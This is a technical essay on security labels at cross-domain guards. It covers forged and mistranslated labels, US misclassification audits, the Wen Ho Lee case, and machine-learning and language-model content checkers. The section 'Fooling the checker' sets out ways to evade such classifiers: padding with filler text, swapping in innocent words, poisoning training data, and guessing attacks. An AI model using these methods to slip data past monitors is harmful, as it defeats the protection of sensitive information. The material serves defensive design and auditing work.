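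An age limit also conflicts with Gjertsen's idea that signed data can be stored on a secret system and leave later under its original label. A single limit can't suit both yesterday's vehicle positions, which are useless and possibly misleading, and a road survey from last spring. Different limits for different kinds of data would be better. The organisation could also keep a list of withdrawn labels for the guard to check, like the list of revoked certificates. But the officer would have to remember to add the road list's label to it when the plans changed.

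Labels that change on a schedule also make the guard's clock a target. If a convoy's departure time is labeled Secret until noon and Restricted after that, anyone who can set the guard's clock forward can get the departure time released early.

### Stealing the key

Someone who steals a key that may sign Restricted labels can attach a validly signed label to any file, including the operations plan, and the file will pass every check in the guard's sequence until the authority revokes the certificate. A stolen key that may sign only Secret labels doesn't help the thief at this guard, which blocks files labelled Secret. Protection should therefore focus on the few keys that can sign lower labels. Keeping these keys in hardware that signs with them but never reveals them makes them difficult to copy, though malware that controls the labelling machine can still use the hardware to sign labels.

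Revoking a stolen signing key blocks forged labels only after someone notices the theft. Investigators can then use the guard's log to review what it released under that key. Revocation also casts doubt on every genuine label made with the key, because a thief can write any creation date into a label. An independent timestamp on each signature would separate the labels signed before the theft from those signed after it. Without one, somebody has to review the genuine documents and sign them again.

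### Mapping labels between nations

The signature protects the label as the originator wrote it. If the guard follows a different policy, it uses a translation of the label, and the signature check does not detect translation errors because they occur after it. Label formats also differ, and the US intelligence community, for example, has its own XML format, described in ODNI's *Information Security Marking Metadata*.

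The supply list is Restricted and releasable only to countries A and C. Suppose B runs its network under its own policy, and an administrator maps the mission's Restricted to B's Restricted but forgets to map the countries. If the software drops values it cannot translate, the new label lists no countries, which the release rule treats as no country restriction. The guard then sends the supply list to B's soldiers, even though the original label was correct and its signature valid. If the software had refused to translate a label with an unknown value, the guard would have stopped the supply list, and someone would have noticed the missing mapping.

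Levels may not correspond either. The United States has no Restricted level. Mapping a partner's Restricted data to Unclassified exposes it, while mapping it to Confidential over-labels it, and a Restricted report sent to the US network and back may return labelled Confidential. Agreements can also combine to give access that the data's owner never approved. If A lets B treat A's Secret data as B's Secret, and B has a similar agreement with C, two correct mappings in a row give C access to A's data.

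NATO's alternative labels let the originator state the equivalent label under another nation's policy and sign it along with the original. The translation then reaches the guard intact, though the originator may not know the other nation's policy well. When the equivalences are in a SPIF instead, whoever maintains that file decides them. Anyone who can alter the file can change what the guard releases without changing any document, so the guard also needs to check a signature on the SPIF.

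For guards, Isode uses a simpler method in which the administrator lists the exact labels that may pass and the guard stops everything else. Isode considers this unmanageable for most other purposes, but at a border between two networks the list may be short enough for a person to read and approve. Isode's mail server converts labels between policies separately from the guard. If a conversion error produces a label that isn't on the list, the guard will stop the message, but if it produces a permitted label, the message will pass.

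### What the standards require

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, set rules for labels long before guards verified signatures on them. From class B1 upwards, internal labels had to represent the security levels of the data accurately. Labels on exported data had to match the internal ones unambiguously and stay associated with the data. On a channel carrying several levels, the protocol had to pair each label clearly with its information. If someone imported unlabelled data, the system had to ask an authorised user for its level and be able to record the answer.

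The Orange Book's label rules do not require signatures. The operating system protected labels by keeping them where ordinary programs could not change them. The kernel that Heckman and colleagues built on, which had passed evaluation at the Orange Book's highest class, attaches a permanent label to each object when it creates it. This protects labels inside one machine, but once data travels, the receiver has to trust the sending machine and every link in between unless it can check a signature.

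The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers the same ground in its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53. Three of its controls apply here:

- AC-4 requires systems to enforce approved rules on the flow of information, inside a system and between connected ones. An optional extension covers flow decisions based on metadata, and asks organisations to consider whether the metadata is accurate, protected against change and strongly bound to the data.
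- AC-16 requires a means of associating security attributes, such as labels, with information in storage, in processing and in transmission, and of keeping them together.
- SC-16 requires systems to associate those attributes with the information they exchange. Its extensions add checks on the attributes' integrity, protection against spoofing, and cryptographic binding.

NIST's standard baselines, the sets of controls it recommends for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, do not include AC-16 or SC-16, so an organisation that relies on labels has to add them itself. Even an organisation that adopts every extension listed here could still release under-labelled data.

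### What a valid signature proves

If the road report passes the signature check, someone or something used the officer's private key to sign this label together with exactly these bytes. A valid certificate means that a certificate authority has attested that the key belongs to the officer, and the authority check confirms that the organisation allows the officer to assign Restricted. These checks don't establish whether Restricted was the right label. If part of the operations plan is still hidden in the file, the signed label covers that part too.

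## How often originators mislabel, and what a wrong label lets out

The best public evidence on how often originators choose the wrong label comes from the United States, where government auditors have several times sampled documents and checked their markings. In some of these samples, most documents had at least one marking error, but many of the errors would not affect whether a guard released the document.

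Suppose the officer correctly labels the road report Restricted but leaves out the line naming the classification guide used. This is a formal error, but the guard still handles the report correctly. Over-labelling the report would keep it from the patrols. Of these three errors, only under-labelling would cause the guard to leak it.

### The audits and their samples

For *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, read 111 documents that five offices under the Secretary of Defense had recently classified. Nobody knew how many classified documents the Defense Department held, so GAO did not attempt a random sample, and it warned that the results could not be generalised to the department.

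In 2010 Congress ordered inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, to look for persistent misclassification. In response, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013) examined 220 classified documents. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Implementation of and Compliance with Certain Classification Requirements* (2013) examined 141 documents, which auditors chose by judgement to cover a broad range of classified work at the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and two legal divisions.

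Two later reports from the DoD Office of Inspector General deal with controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is material such as personnel or contract records that isn't classified but that law or policy still requires the government to protect. *Audit of the DoD's Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information Program* (2023) sampled 300 of the 5,527 documents that ten parts of the department had supplied as containing CUI. *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026) adds a smaller set from earlier inquiries into military aid to Ukraine. Inspectors grouped over 100 documents into 40 types, so that dozens of near-identical orders counted once.

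| Audit | Sample | Missing or faulty markings | Doubts about the level or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2006 | 111 classified documents | 93 documents (84%), 213 errors | 29 documents (26%) |
| DoD Office of Inspector General, 2013 | 220 classified documents | 70% of documents had some discrepancy | 23 documents (about 10%) |
| DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2013 | 141 classified documents | 357 errors | Several documents |
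| DoD Office of Inspector General, 2023 | 300 CUI documents | 139 had no CUI header and footer, 145 no designation block | Outside the document check |
| DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026 | 40 types of CUI document | 28 types had no designation block or an outdated marking | All 12 other types carried a restriction |

### Errors of form

American rules require a classified document to show its level, name the person who classified it, identify the source or guide behind the decision, and give a date or event for declassification, among other things. Just over half of the 357 errors at the Justice Department concerned the classifier's identity or the source. GAO found that 42% of its documents lacked required source information and that 25% had improper declassification instructions. In the Pentagon's 2013 sample, 52% of documents had a problem in the block that holds these details, and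 every e-mail the inspectors reviewed contained an error in marking or classification.

A guard that compares levels, categories and countries doesn't use the classifier's name or the source, but their absence causes trouble later. If officials raise the classification of a Secret plan, someone has to find the documents that drew on it, and a search will miss any without a source line. The declassification date can affect a guard directly if software lowers the label when the date arrives. For documents that drew on several sources, the rule is to use the longest period among them, but many of the Justice officials whom the auditors interviewed said that they made an educated guess. If the guessed date is too early, the software will lower the label too soon, and the guard could release information that still needs protection.

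The count also depends on who does the checking. Parts of the Pentagon reviewed more than 48,000 of their own CUI documents from 2023 and 26,000 from 2024, and reported that 9% and 11% had no designation block, the box on the first page that identifies the responsible office and any limits on distribution. Auditors from the DoD Office of Inspector General found the block missing from 48% of the 300 documents they checked, and the office concluded that the problem is more widespread than those reviews found. That is plausible, but neither sample was random and they covered different documents, so lenient self-assessment may not explain the whole gap.

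A single office can also change the overall error rate substantially. All 44 documents that the 2023 auditors took from one Army support command lacked both the CUI header and the block. Excluding that command lowers the share of documents with no header from 46% to 37%. The operator of a particular guard can therefore learn little from a Pentagon-wide error rate about the offices that send documents through it.

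### Labels that are too high

GAO's doubts about its 29 documents were mostly about over-labelling. In 16 instances its staff questioned whether everything marked as classified met the criteria. They put their questions to the offices concerned, and three offices replied about 17 documents. For 13 of these, GAO had asked whether all the information marked Confidential or Secret needed to be classified. The offices conceded that the information in five was unclassified and that a sixth should drop from Secret to Confidential. They gave no opinion on three. The originators therefore accepted nearly half of these challenges, which makes GAO's figure more informative than a bare count of disagreements.

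The Pentagon inspectors found a template that automatically marked a report Secret although its content amounted to "nothing significant to report". They also found that an author had classified an analysis of a publicly available report on corruption without citing any authority for doing so. Justice Department auditors found classified passages that only quoted unclassified laws. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General saw no sign of widespread misclassification in its sample, but it thought the department was susceptible to it.

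A far higher estimate, often cited in this debate, came from a senior Pentagon security official, who told Congress in 2004 that half of the department's information might be over-classified, counting cases where the level was only one step too high. None of these audits tested that estimate. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* criticized the 2013 inspectors for mostly studying how people classify and neglecting what they classify and why. The criticism has merit, because a document can have every line filled in correctly and still contain nothing worth protecting. The piece also noted that there was no generally accepted definition of over-classification. Both 2013 teams borrowed a working definition from the office that oversees classification across the government.

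Distribution limits can be too strict as well. All 12 types of Ukraine document that had a designation block restricted who could receive them, and eight limited circulation to federal employees, or to federal employees and contractors. The inspectors traced this partly to contradictory guidance. One training aid suggested that such documents could go to Congress, while the official description of the same markings excluded anyone outside the executive branch. The department's mandatory course listed "None" as an option without explaining when to choose it.

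Over-labelling may lead staff to bypass the guard and lose some respect for labels in general. The Federation of American Scientists noted that Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who leaked large quantities of American secrets, had both cited a belief that the government was wrongly withholding information. The inspectors did not examine whether other staff share that belief or how often it leads to leaks.

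### Labels that are too low

None of these audits gives a rate of under-labelling, and their samples were badly suited to finding one. GAO and both 2013 teams read documents that somebody had already classified. Such a sample can include a Top Secret paper marked Secret, but not a Secret paper marked Unclassified. The 2023 sample has a similar gap. The auditors drew it from documents that the offices had identified as containing CUI, so a sensitive document that nobody had recognised as sensitive would not have been among the 5,527.

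Some of the findings could reflect under-labelling. The Pentagon's 2013 review described its 23 doubtful documents as "misclassified or over-classified" without separating the two, so it is unclear how many labels, if any, were too low. GAO found ten instances in which a document seemed to treat similar information inconsistently. More than 60% of the Pentagon classifiers asked had seen similar information classified at different levels. If the information really was the same, at least one of the labels was wrong, but it could have been either the high one or the low one.

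The Justice audit comes closest to documenting errors that would lead a guard to leak data. Its auditors counted 46 missing or incorrect dissemination controls, which are markings that restrict who may receive a document beyond the limits set by its classification level. One example is NOFORN, which forbids release to foreign nationals. FBI and DEA officials said that staff had sometimes failed to carry these markings over from the source. If an American author copies a paragraph from a NOFORN report into a Secret summary and omits the marking, the summary's label has no country restriction, and a guard may send it to a Secret network shared with allies. But the 46 errors include incorrect markings, which may be too strict, so the figure isn't a count of potential leaks.

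Missing CUI headers are harder to interpret. A guard that stops unlabelled objects would hold these documents back, while one that gives them a default label at the lowest level might release them. The auditors also examined the visible page, and a file with no header could still have a machine-readable label, while a file whose author typed the header by hand could lack one.

Even a reliable figure for under-labelling across a whole network would understate the share of under-labelled documents among those a guard releases. Suppose a Secret network holds 10,000 documents, of which 9,000 deserve Secret and 1,000 deserve Restricted. Originators wrongly label 1% of the Secret documents Restricted, and 30% of the Restricted documents Secret. The guard to a Restricted network would then pass 790 documents, 700 of them correctly labelled and 90 that should have been labelled Secret. More than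 11% of the released documents would be under-labelled, although originators under-labelled only 1% of the Secret ones. Without any over-labelling, the guard would pass 1,090 documents, and the same 90 would make up about 8% of them. These numbers are invented, but the effect appears wherever sensitive documents greatly outnumber harmless ones.

The audits suggest that ordinary habits push labels upwards. Most of the Pentagon staff who had met conflicting levels said that they chose the higher one, which the inspectors called a "better-safe-than-sorry approach", although the presidential order on classification requires the lower level when there is significant doubt. Under-labelling is therefore probably rarer than over-labelling in routine paperwork. That may not hold for exports, because a document reaches the guard with a low label when someone wanted to send it, and that person had a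 reason to see it as harmless.

### Why honest people choose the wrong label

Haste causes many labeling errors, and software can make them easier to commit. The DoD Office of Inspector General attributed some of the e-mail marking problems to tools that offered a default classification level, which a busy user could accept without considering the content. The Pentagon planned to require tools that have no default and block unmarked messages. Users would then have to choose a level, though a hurried user could still choose the wrong one. At the Justice Department, officials who prepare surveillance applications for a special court feared that following the full procedure for derivative classification would slow their work.

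Some classification guides are unclear or contradictory, though they are supposed to settle most questions in advance. In several Justice guides, auditors found subjects that could be anywhere from unclassified to Top Secret, without a full explanation of how to choose the level. The DEA's guide had two entries for information that foreign governments supply in confidence, one making it Secret and the other making it unclassified but law enforcement sensitive. Someone could follow that guide carefully and still under-label a document.

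Staff may also be using an old guide, or none. GAO found that 17 Pentagon organisations had an estimated 2,243 guides between them, while the department's central library held about 1,400. Navy and Air Force officials showed GAO guides that nobody had reviewed within the required five years. An FBI official who classified a nomination to the terrorist watchlist had followed the practice of an agency where he used to work instead of the FBI's rules. He agreed that the document should have been unclassified.

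Compilation is harder to regulate because no single item looks sensitive. The Justice Department's guide made a collection of individually unclassified items Confidential if together they gave insight into the department's staffing, capabilities or vulnerabilities, but it did not explain which combinations would do so. An author could miss the danger and under-label a list, or see danger in a harmless list and over-label it. Officials in the National Security Division gave concern about compilation as one reason for classifying a report that the auditors thought contained no classified detail.

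The auditors thought the FBI's guides handled such questions better, because they gave examples. For example, an agent may tell a supervisor the type number of a case, which is unclassified, but linking a case file number to a particular threat country or organisation is Secret. A similar rule would catch the officer's list of six roads if someone had foreseen that combination and written it down.

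Mistakes also spread by copying. The Justice auditors noted that officials who replied to or forwarded an incorrectly marked e-mail didn't know what they should correct, so one error could pass through a whole exchange. Derivative classification has the same weakness on a larger scale. The Pentagon estimated that fewer than 1% of its 63.8 million classification decisions between 2000 and 2004 were original. The rest relied on earlier decisions, so one mistaken entry in a guide could put the wrong level on thousands of documents even if everyone followed the guide correctly.

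Training helps with the simpler errors. In 2013, Justice Department auditors found that three of the department's branches were treating derivative decisions as original ones, partly because officials misunderstood the difference. In a follow-up, the department's Office of the Inspector General reported that original decisions fell from 4,455 in the 2013 fiscal year to none in 2015, and took this as a sign that staff now understood the rules better. But it is easier to teach staff to stop using a category than to teach them to judge what is sensitive.

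Progress at the Pentagon was slower. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2016) found that the department had fully carried out two of its 13 recommendations from 2013 and partly carried out the other 11. In its report on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the Signal messaging app, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) was still asking a military command to review its procedures for marking the separate portions of classified documents. Without portion markings, a guard designed to remove sensitive parts and pass the rest has to treat the document as a whole.

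Originators also have little personal reason to get labels right. The 2013 inspectors found no rewards for accurate classification, and none of their interviewees knew of the department ever punishing anyone for getting it wrong. An author whose over-cautious label delays a patrol's road report will probably never hear about it.

### Los Alamos and the unclassified mark

The best-known American case of deliberate relabelling involves a system that released files based on how a user had marked them. It belonged to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The indictment in *United States of America vs. Wen Ho Lee*, which a grand jury returned in December 1999 in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, describes how the laboratory divided its computers into four partitions. The Open partition, known as green, was for unclassified work, and its users needed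 no security clearance. The Secure partition, known as red, handled classified and unclassified work together and admitted only people with a Q clearance, which covers Top Secret information and data on nuclear weapons.

Scientists had good reasons to move files from red to green. For example, they could run an unclassified calculation on the red machines and then send the results back to the open network. A Q-cleared user working on a red machine marked the file as unclassified and then "down-partitioned" it, which made it a green file. The user was responsible for checking that it contained nothing classified. In the terms used for guards, the user was the labelling authority and down-partitioning was a label-based release, so one person could both label a file and release it.

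Lee was a hydrodynamics specialist in the laboratory's weapons design division. The indictment alleges that in 1993 and 1994 he collected classified weapons files on the red partition, packed them into archive files, marked the archives unclassified, down-partitioned them and saved them in his green directories. It also alleges that he usually deleted the relabelled copies from the red side afterwards. The archives allegedly included source code for programs that simulate nuclear weapons and input files giving the dimensions of particular devices.

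In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one of the 59 counts, unlawful retention of national defence information, and prosecutors dropped the rest. No jury ruled on the indictment's allegation that he had falsely marked the files. Lee said he had made the copies as backups.

If the allegation is true, an authorised user applied the mark and the system moved the files as its rules allowed, so nothing in the computer system had to fail. A digital signature on the mark would have confirmed that Lee applied it, which might have helped investigators but would not have stopped the transfer.

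An archive's single label can also hide a mixture of classified and unclassified files. The indictment describes an archive of 25 files, of which 22 were unclassified and three contained Confidential images from a weapon simulation. An honest colleague who checked it by opening three files at random would have a (22 × 21 × 20) / (25 × 24 × 23), or about 67%, chance of seeing only unclassified ones. An originator can similarly under-label an archive by accident after checking only the files at the top of the list.

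The classification of the files was in dispute. When Lee copied them, they carried a lesser handling category, "Protect as Restricted Data", which the laboratory used for large volumes of computer output that might contain weapons information but that nobody had reviewed in detail. ("Restricted Data" is the American legal term for nuclear weapons information and is unrelated to the level Restricted.) Officials formally classified the files as Secret or Confidential only after the laboratory had fired Lee in March 1999. The levels in the indictment therefore came from a review done after he allegedly marked the files.

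The later review matters much more for judging how serious the alleged act was than for deciding whether the mark was right. Data in a category for unreviewed material that might be sensitive should not be treated as unclassified. Under the rules as the indictment states them, a user had no grounds for marking a file free of classified material without first establishing that it was. Users can also mislabel unreviewed data without any dishonesty. Someone who needs the file elsewhere has to choose a label, and may take the lack of a formal classification as evidence that the file is harmless.

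An auditor who judges old labels by a later review may also count as wrong a decision that was reasonable at the time. The reverse happens when officials raise the level of information that was correctly labelled on release, as with the road list after the choice of route. Changing a label does not affect copies that have already left. American rules allow officials to reclassify information that they have properly declassified and released to the public only if they can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention. For documents held by individuals, most of the holders must be known and within reach, and it must be possible to get every copy back from them. A guard's log may show which network received a file, but people on that network may have forwarded it before anyone corrects the label.

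## Checking labels against content and auditing releases

An organisation may never recover a wrongly labelled document once it has left the network, so it has good reason to check the label before release. A content checker is software at the guard that reads a document and estimates its proper security level. If the estimate is higher than the level on the label, the guard holds the document and alerts a person, even if the label permits release.

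The checker can stop a document, but it cannot release one that the label would block. If the road report arrives with a Secret label and the checker estimates Restricted, the guard still stops it, though the software could alert the officer that the label looks too high. The checker can catch an originator's mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. If the same program suggests the label when the officer saves the report and checks it at the guard, it will repeat its mistake.

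### From word lists to learned classifiers

The simplest checker is a dirty word list, which contains terms that suggest sensitive content. *Advanced Classification Lists (Dirty Word Lists) for Automatic Security Classification* (Engelstad, Hammer and colleagues, 2015) describes how guards use such a list to estimate a document's level and block the document if that level is too high for the destination. The guard may also quarantine the document for a person to inspect. People usually write these lists by hand. A guard with "advance" on its list would block a request for an advance payment on gravel but release the six road names that reveal the route.

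A learned classifier learns which terms matter, and how much, from documents that already have labels. In one common method, a word that occurs *t* times in a document and appears in *d* of the collection's *N* documents gets the weight *t* × ln(*N*/*d*). In a collection of 10,000 documents, one mention of "road", which appears in 5,000, has a weight of 0.7. One mention of a code name that appears in only ten has a weight of 6.9. Training then gives each word a coefficient, which is positive if the word makes Secret more likely and negative if it makes Secret less likely. The classifier multiplies the weights by the coefficients, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the document is Secret.

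Such a model can have tens of thousands of coefficients, too many for a security officer to check. Engelstad and colleagues therefore used machine learning to produce a much shorter list that people could read. One technique, the lasso, penalises the total size of the coefficients during training, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. If "bridge" is high on the remaining list only because one operation in the training documents involved a bridge, an officer can see that and delete the word.

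Hammer and colleagues tested machine learning for classifying documents by topic, and thought the results promising enough for a tool that helps people choose labels. But topic is only a rough guide to sensitivity. A report on every road in a district and a list of the six roads needed for an advance have the same topic, but the list is more sensitive because it could reveal the plan.

Researchers also have trouble finding realistic test documents, because governments do not publish their current secrets. *DISC*, a dataset paper, explains that studies have to use declassified, leaked or otherwise public material. This material is often old, and its labels are the ones officials chose at the time, including any mistakes.

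### How accurate the classifiers are

In *Devil in the details*, a 2017 paper from NATO's communications agency, Richter and Wrona tested classifiers on NATO's archive of more than 30,000 declassified documents. They took equal numbers of Confidential, Secret and Top Secret documents, trained four types of classifier on 70% of them and tested on the rest. The best, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, assigned the right level to close to 80% of the documents. An earlier NATO test with a commercial product had reached about the same accuracy, and combining several models did not improve on it.

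Accuracy alone does not show how many leaks a checker would prevent. Two checkers can each classify 80 of 100 documents correctly, while one rates the remaining 20 too high and the other rates them too low. Richter and Wrona therefore scored the direction and size of each mistake. A Confidential document classified as Top Secret counts as +2, and a Top Secret document classified as Confidential counts as −2. They called these equal weights arbitrary and wanted subject experts to set the real ones.

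They also assumed that the original markings were correct. If originators in the 1950s over-labelled as freely as the American audits suggest later ones did, the models learned to do the same. And because no document was marked below Confidential, the test could not show how well the models separate Restricted from Secret, as the guard in our example must.

Richter and Wrona did not think the classifiers were accurate enough to work alone, so they proposed using them to assist the people who would review documents passing between domains at NATO's planned Information Clearing House. The software would suggest a security level for each document and give a confidence score. Staff would first measure how often the suggestions were correct at each score, then set a threshold below which a document gets a full review. A threshold set using old committee papers would need new tests before anyone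 used it on chat messages.

Classifiers can also score well by reading markings left in the text. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) showed this effect in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, using American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks had published. The cables carry their original classifications, and many also have traces of them in the text, such as "(S)" at the start of a paragraph. A simple word-weight classifier reached 99% accuracy on the raw cables. The same method reached 86% on a set of 16,000 cables with the traces removed.

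A guard can usefully search for these traces. If the officer pastes in a paragraph from the operations plan and leaves its "(S)" in place, a search for that marking will find the mistake with almost no effort, though it will miss anything a careful insider has cleaned up first.

On the cleaned cables, the best model was BERT, a neural network that reads each word in the context of the words around it. It classified 89% of the cables correctly and recognised 87% of the sensitive ones. But the test had only two classes, and Zainab and colleagues put cables marked NOFORN in the same class as other Secret and Confidential ones, so it didn't measure whether a model would notice a missing restriction on foreign readers.

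### Language models as checkers

In a 2025 MIT Lincoln Laboratory report, *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, Gelbard and Hamilton compared older methods with newer language models on declassified American documents. DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, found more than 70% of the Top Secret documents. The older methods had similar overall accuracy but found fewer Top Secret documents, because these were rare in the collection. A model that misses a Top Secret document may still label it Secret, and a guard to a Restricted network would then block it. Gelbard and Hamilton cautioned that their training data was limited and the human labels were uncertain, and they suggested giving future models the official classification guides to consult.

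Larger language models can follow written instructions about what counts as sensitive. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) asked one to find sentences that the American government may withhold because they reveal its internal deliberations. They compared eight ways of using the model. The best one combined step-by-step reasoning with examples based on errors, and it beat earlier classifiers on recall, the share of sensitive sentences found, and on F2. F2 combines recall (*R*) with precision (*P*), the share of flagged sentences that are sensitive, as 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*), which gives recall more weight. This suits a release check, where missing a sensitive sentence usually does more harm than a false alarm.

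They ran the model, Qwen3.5 9B, on their own hardware, because sending unreviewed documents to an outside company is often legally or politically unacceptable. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) gives the same reason for a local system, since a checker that sends documents to a cloud service creates the exposure it is meant to prevent. A guard's operator also has to protect the checker, because a model trained on secrets may reveal some of them to anyone who obtains a copy.

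Content checks are easier when the software can search for something specific. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks in systems made of several AI agents, searches first for unique markers planted in the private data, then for fixed formats such as card numbers, and finally uses a language model to recognise paraphrases. A staff could plant similar markers in the hidden fields of every Secret file. If the officer cuts the operations plan down to a page of roads and the marker remains, the guard can identify the page as coming from a Secret file without interpreting the text, though retyping the text would remove the marker.

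### Many false alarms for each real one

Suppose a guard receives 10,000 objects whose labels permit release, and originators have under-labelled 50 of them. A checker catches 80% of the under-labelled objects and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It raises 40 true alarms and 199 false ones, and lets the other 10 under-labelled objects through.

Only about one alarm in six is real, even though the checker passes 98% of correctly labelled objects. This is because correctly labelled objects far outnumber mislabelled ones. At five minutes each, the 239 alarms take a reviewer about 20 hours, against more than 800 hours to read all 10,000 objects. If the reviewer judges every alarm correctly, the share of leaks among released objects falls from 0.5% to about 0.1%.

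The rates published for real classifiers give similar results. Zainab and colleagues' figures for BERT imply that it flagged about 8% of the non-sensitive cables. The table applies BERT's rates, and those *AgentLeak* reports for its detection threshold, to the same 10,000 objects. The three rows can't be used to rank the classifiers, because the tasks differ and neither test used under-labelled military documents.

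| Source of the rates | Under-labelled objects caught | Other objects flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 80% | 2% | 40 | 199 | 10 |
| BERT, from Zainab and colleagues | 87% | 8% | 43 | about 800 | 7 |
| *AgentLeak* | 93% | under 5% | 46 | under 500 | 4 |

Even these catch rates may be too optimistic. The tests measure how well a model recognises sensitive documents in general, but a checker at a guard has to recognise the ones that somebody thought were harmless, which are probably harder for software too.

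If originators improve and under-label five objects instead of 50, the checker raises four true alarms and 200 false ones. A reviewer who dismisses 50 false alarms for each real one may start dismissing them all. In a 2017 abstract in the CPS-VO bibliography, Kongsgård and his co-authors wrote that systems scanning outgoing traffic were "plagued with a high false positive rate". They proposed computing a second score from the systems' combined output to help detect insiders.

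Combining each person's alarms can help show when they are unlikely to be due to chance. If the checker wrongly flags 2% of documents, an honest employee who exports 50 a month should cause about one false alarm. If alarms were independent, eight in a month would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 employee-months. They often are not, because an engineer who writes about roads near the front will keep using the words that trigger the checker. A high count is therefore a reason to look at someone's exports, but weak evidence of disloyalty.

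A guard's operator can also choose what happens when the guard raises an alarm. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company's gateway for requests to outside AI models, which can block a request, remove the sensitive parts, or replace them with realistic substitutes. Each use has its own setting, partly because tolerance for false alarms varies. The paper presents the check only as a way to reduce exposure, in addition to classifying the data.

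### Comparing a document with its workspace

A general classifier has little chance of recognising the list of six roads as sensitive, because the list is sensitive only in relation to one particular plan. The FFI researchers proposed giving the checker that plan. In *Data loss prevention based on text classification in controlled environments*, Kongsgård, Nordbotten and colleagues (2016) proposed monitoring every document that enters a workspace, which they call a controlled environment, and using those documents to judge what people write inside it.

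Suppose the officer's workspace has received the Secret operations plan and a Restricted road survey. When the officer exports a new document, the checker treats it as a search query and measures how closely each import matches it. In a simple version, each import adds weight to its own label in proportion to its similarity. If the new document scores 0.6 against the plan and 0.2 against the survey, Secret gets three quarters of the weight, and a Restricted label would raise an alarm. A plain description of road surfaces might score 0.1 and 0.7, and would pass with a Restricted label.

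This check is more precise than the flow rule described earlier, which denied a Restricted label to anything written while the plan was open. The checker tests whether the plan's content has reached the new document, so the officer can read the plan and still export a harmless report. It also doesn't need to have been trained on this kind of secret.

Kongsgård and colleagues were particularly interested in text changed by copying paragraphs into a new document, summarising or rewriting. They reported that their method improved detection of wrongly classified documents after such changes. The notes to the published paper, *Data Loss Prevention Based on Text Classification in Controlled Environments*, list a commercial rewriting program and Google's translation service, which suggests that the researchers used software to disguise text.

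In their 2017 study, Kongsgård and colleagues built the environments from the guard's audit trail, its record of what had come in, and demonstrated the method on a real collection of classified and unclassified documents. The University of Oslo's announcement of Kongsgård's thesis claimed only that inspecting all transfers this way would make leaks less likely.

The method depends on complete and correctly labelled imports. If the officer learned the route at a briefing, the plan may never have entered the workspace, leaving the checker nothing to compare the list with. If someone mislabelled the plan Restricted on import, a close match to it will support the wrong label. The method would also help little in a workspace shared by the whole headquarters, because almost any report resembles something Secret in a collection that large.

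### Fooling the checker

An insider can carry out the manipulation that Kongsgård and colleagues warned of by changing the document rather than the checker. If the checker scores words by their share of the text, ten words that suggest sensitive content make up 5% of a 200-word report. Adding 1,800 words of lunch menus reduces that to 0.5%. Scoring each paragraph separately and acting on the highest score defeats this trick, but the insider can still replace sensitive words with innocent ones, such as "picnic" for "advance".

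Some models process only part of a document. Zainab and colleagues limited BERT to 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, while the median sensitive cable had 276 words. A guard with the same limit would miss a secret in the last paragraph of a long report. To catch it, the guard would have to check the document in overlapping pieces, which creates more chances for a false alarm.

An attacker may instead corrupt the data the checker learns from. In a controlled environment, someone could import several files that repeat the plan's wording under Restricted labels, so that the new document matches more Restricted files than Secret ones. If the checker learns from reviewers' decisions, an insider could keep submitting borderline documents and getting reviewers to clear them until the model accepts similar text. The operator should control which imports and decisions count as evidence,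 and test each new version of the model on a fixed set of documents before using it.

In a 2015 paper whose subtitle names integrity and guessing attacks, Engelstad warned of pitfalls in combining guards with automatic labelling tools. Guessing attacks work because a user can learn from which texts a checker stops. Suppose someone on the Secret network is not entitled to know the route of an advance. He writes six short reports, each naming a different road as the route, and submits them to a checker trained on the operations plan. If the checker stops only one, he learns which road it is, and he can explain the single alarm as a mistake.

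Guessing also helps someone who already has the secret and wants to get it out. For example, malware can submit one version after another until one passes. The guard can limit attempts and send detailed results only to security staff, but honest originators then wait longer to learn what was wrong. A controlled environment has an advantage if its checker compares documents only with those the user may already read, because its alarms then reveal nothing new to that user.

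### Auditing by random sample

The checker's alarm record does not include the wrong labels it missed. To estimate how many get through, someone has to read a random sample of the documents the guard released. The American audits could not provide this estimate because their samples were preselected.

If a share *p* of releases is under-labelled, one randomly chosen release is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that *p* is below 1% needs enough clean documents that a clean sample would be unlikely if *p* were 1% or more. The condition is

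0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

So 299 releases without a fault are enough. For a limit of 0.1%, the same calculation gives about 2,995. As a rule of thumb, *n* releases without a fault support a limit of about 3/*n*.

A sample of 299 documents supports the 1% limit only if the auditor finds no faults. An auditor who decides beforehand to tolerate one fault needs 473. If the auditor instead starts with 299, finds a fault and then reads more until the total looks acceptable, the result gives less confidence, because a bad guard has had a second chance to pass. Auditors who recognise only 80% of under-labelled documents need to find no faults in 373 documents instead of 299.

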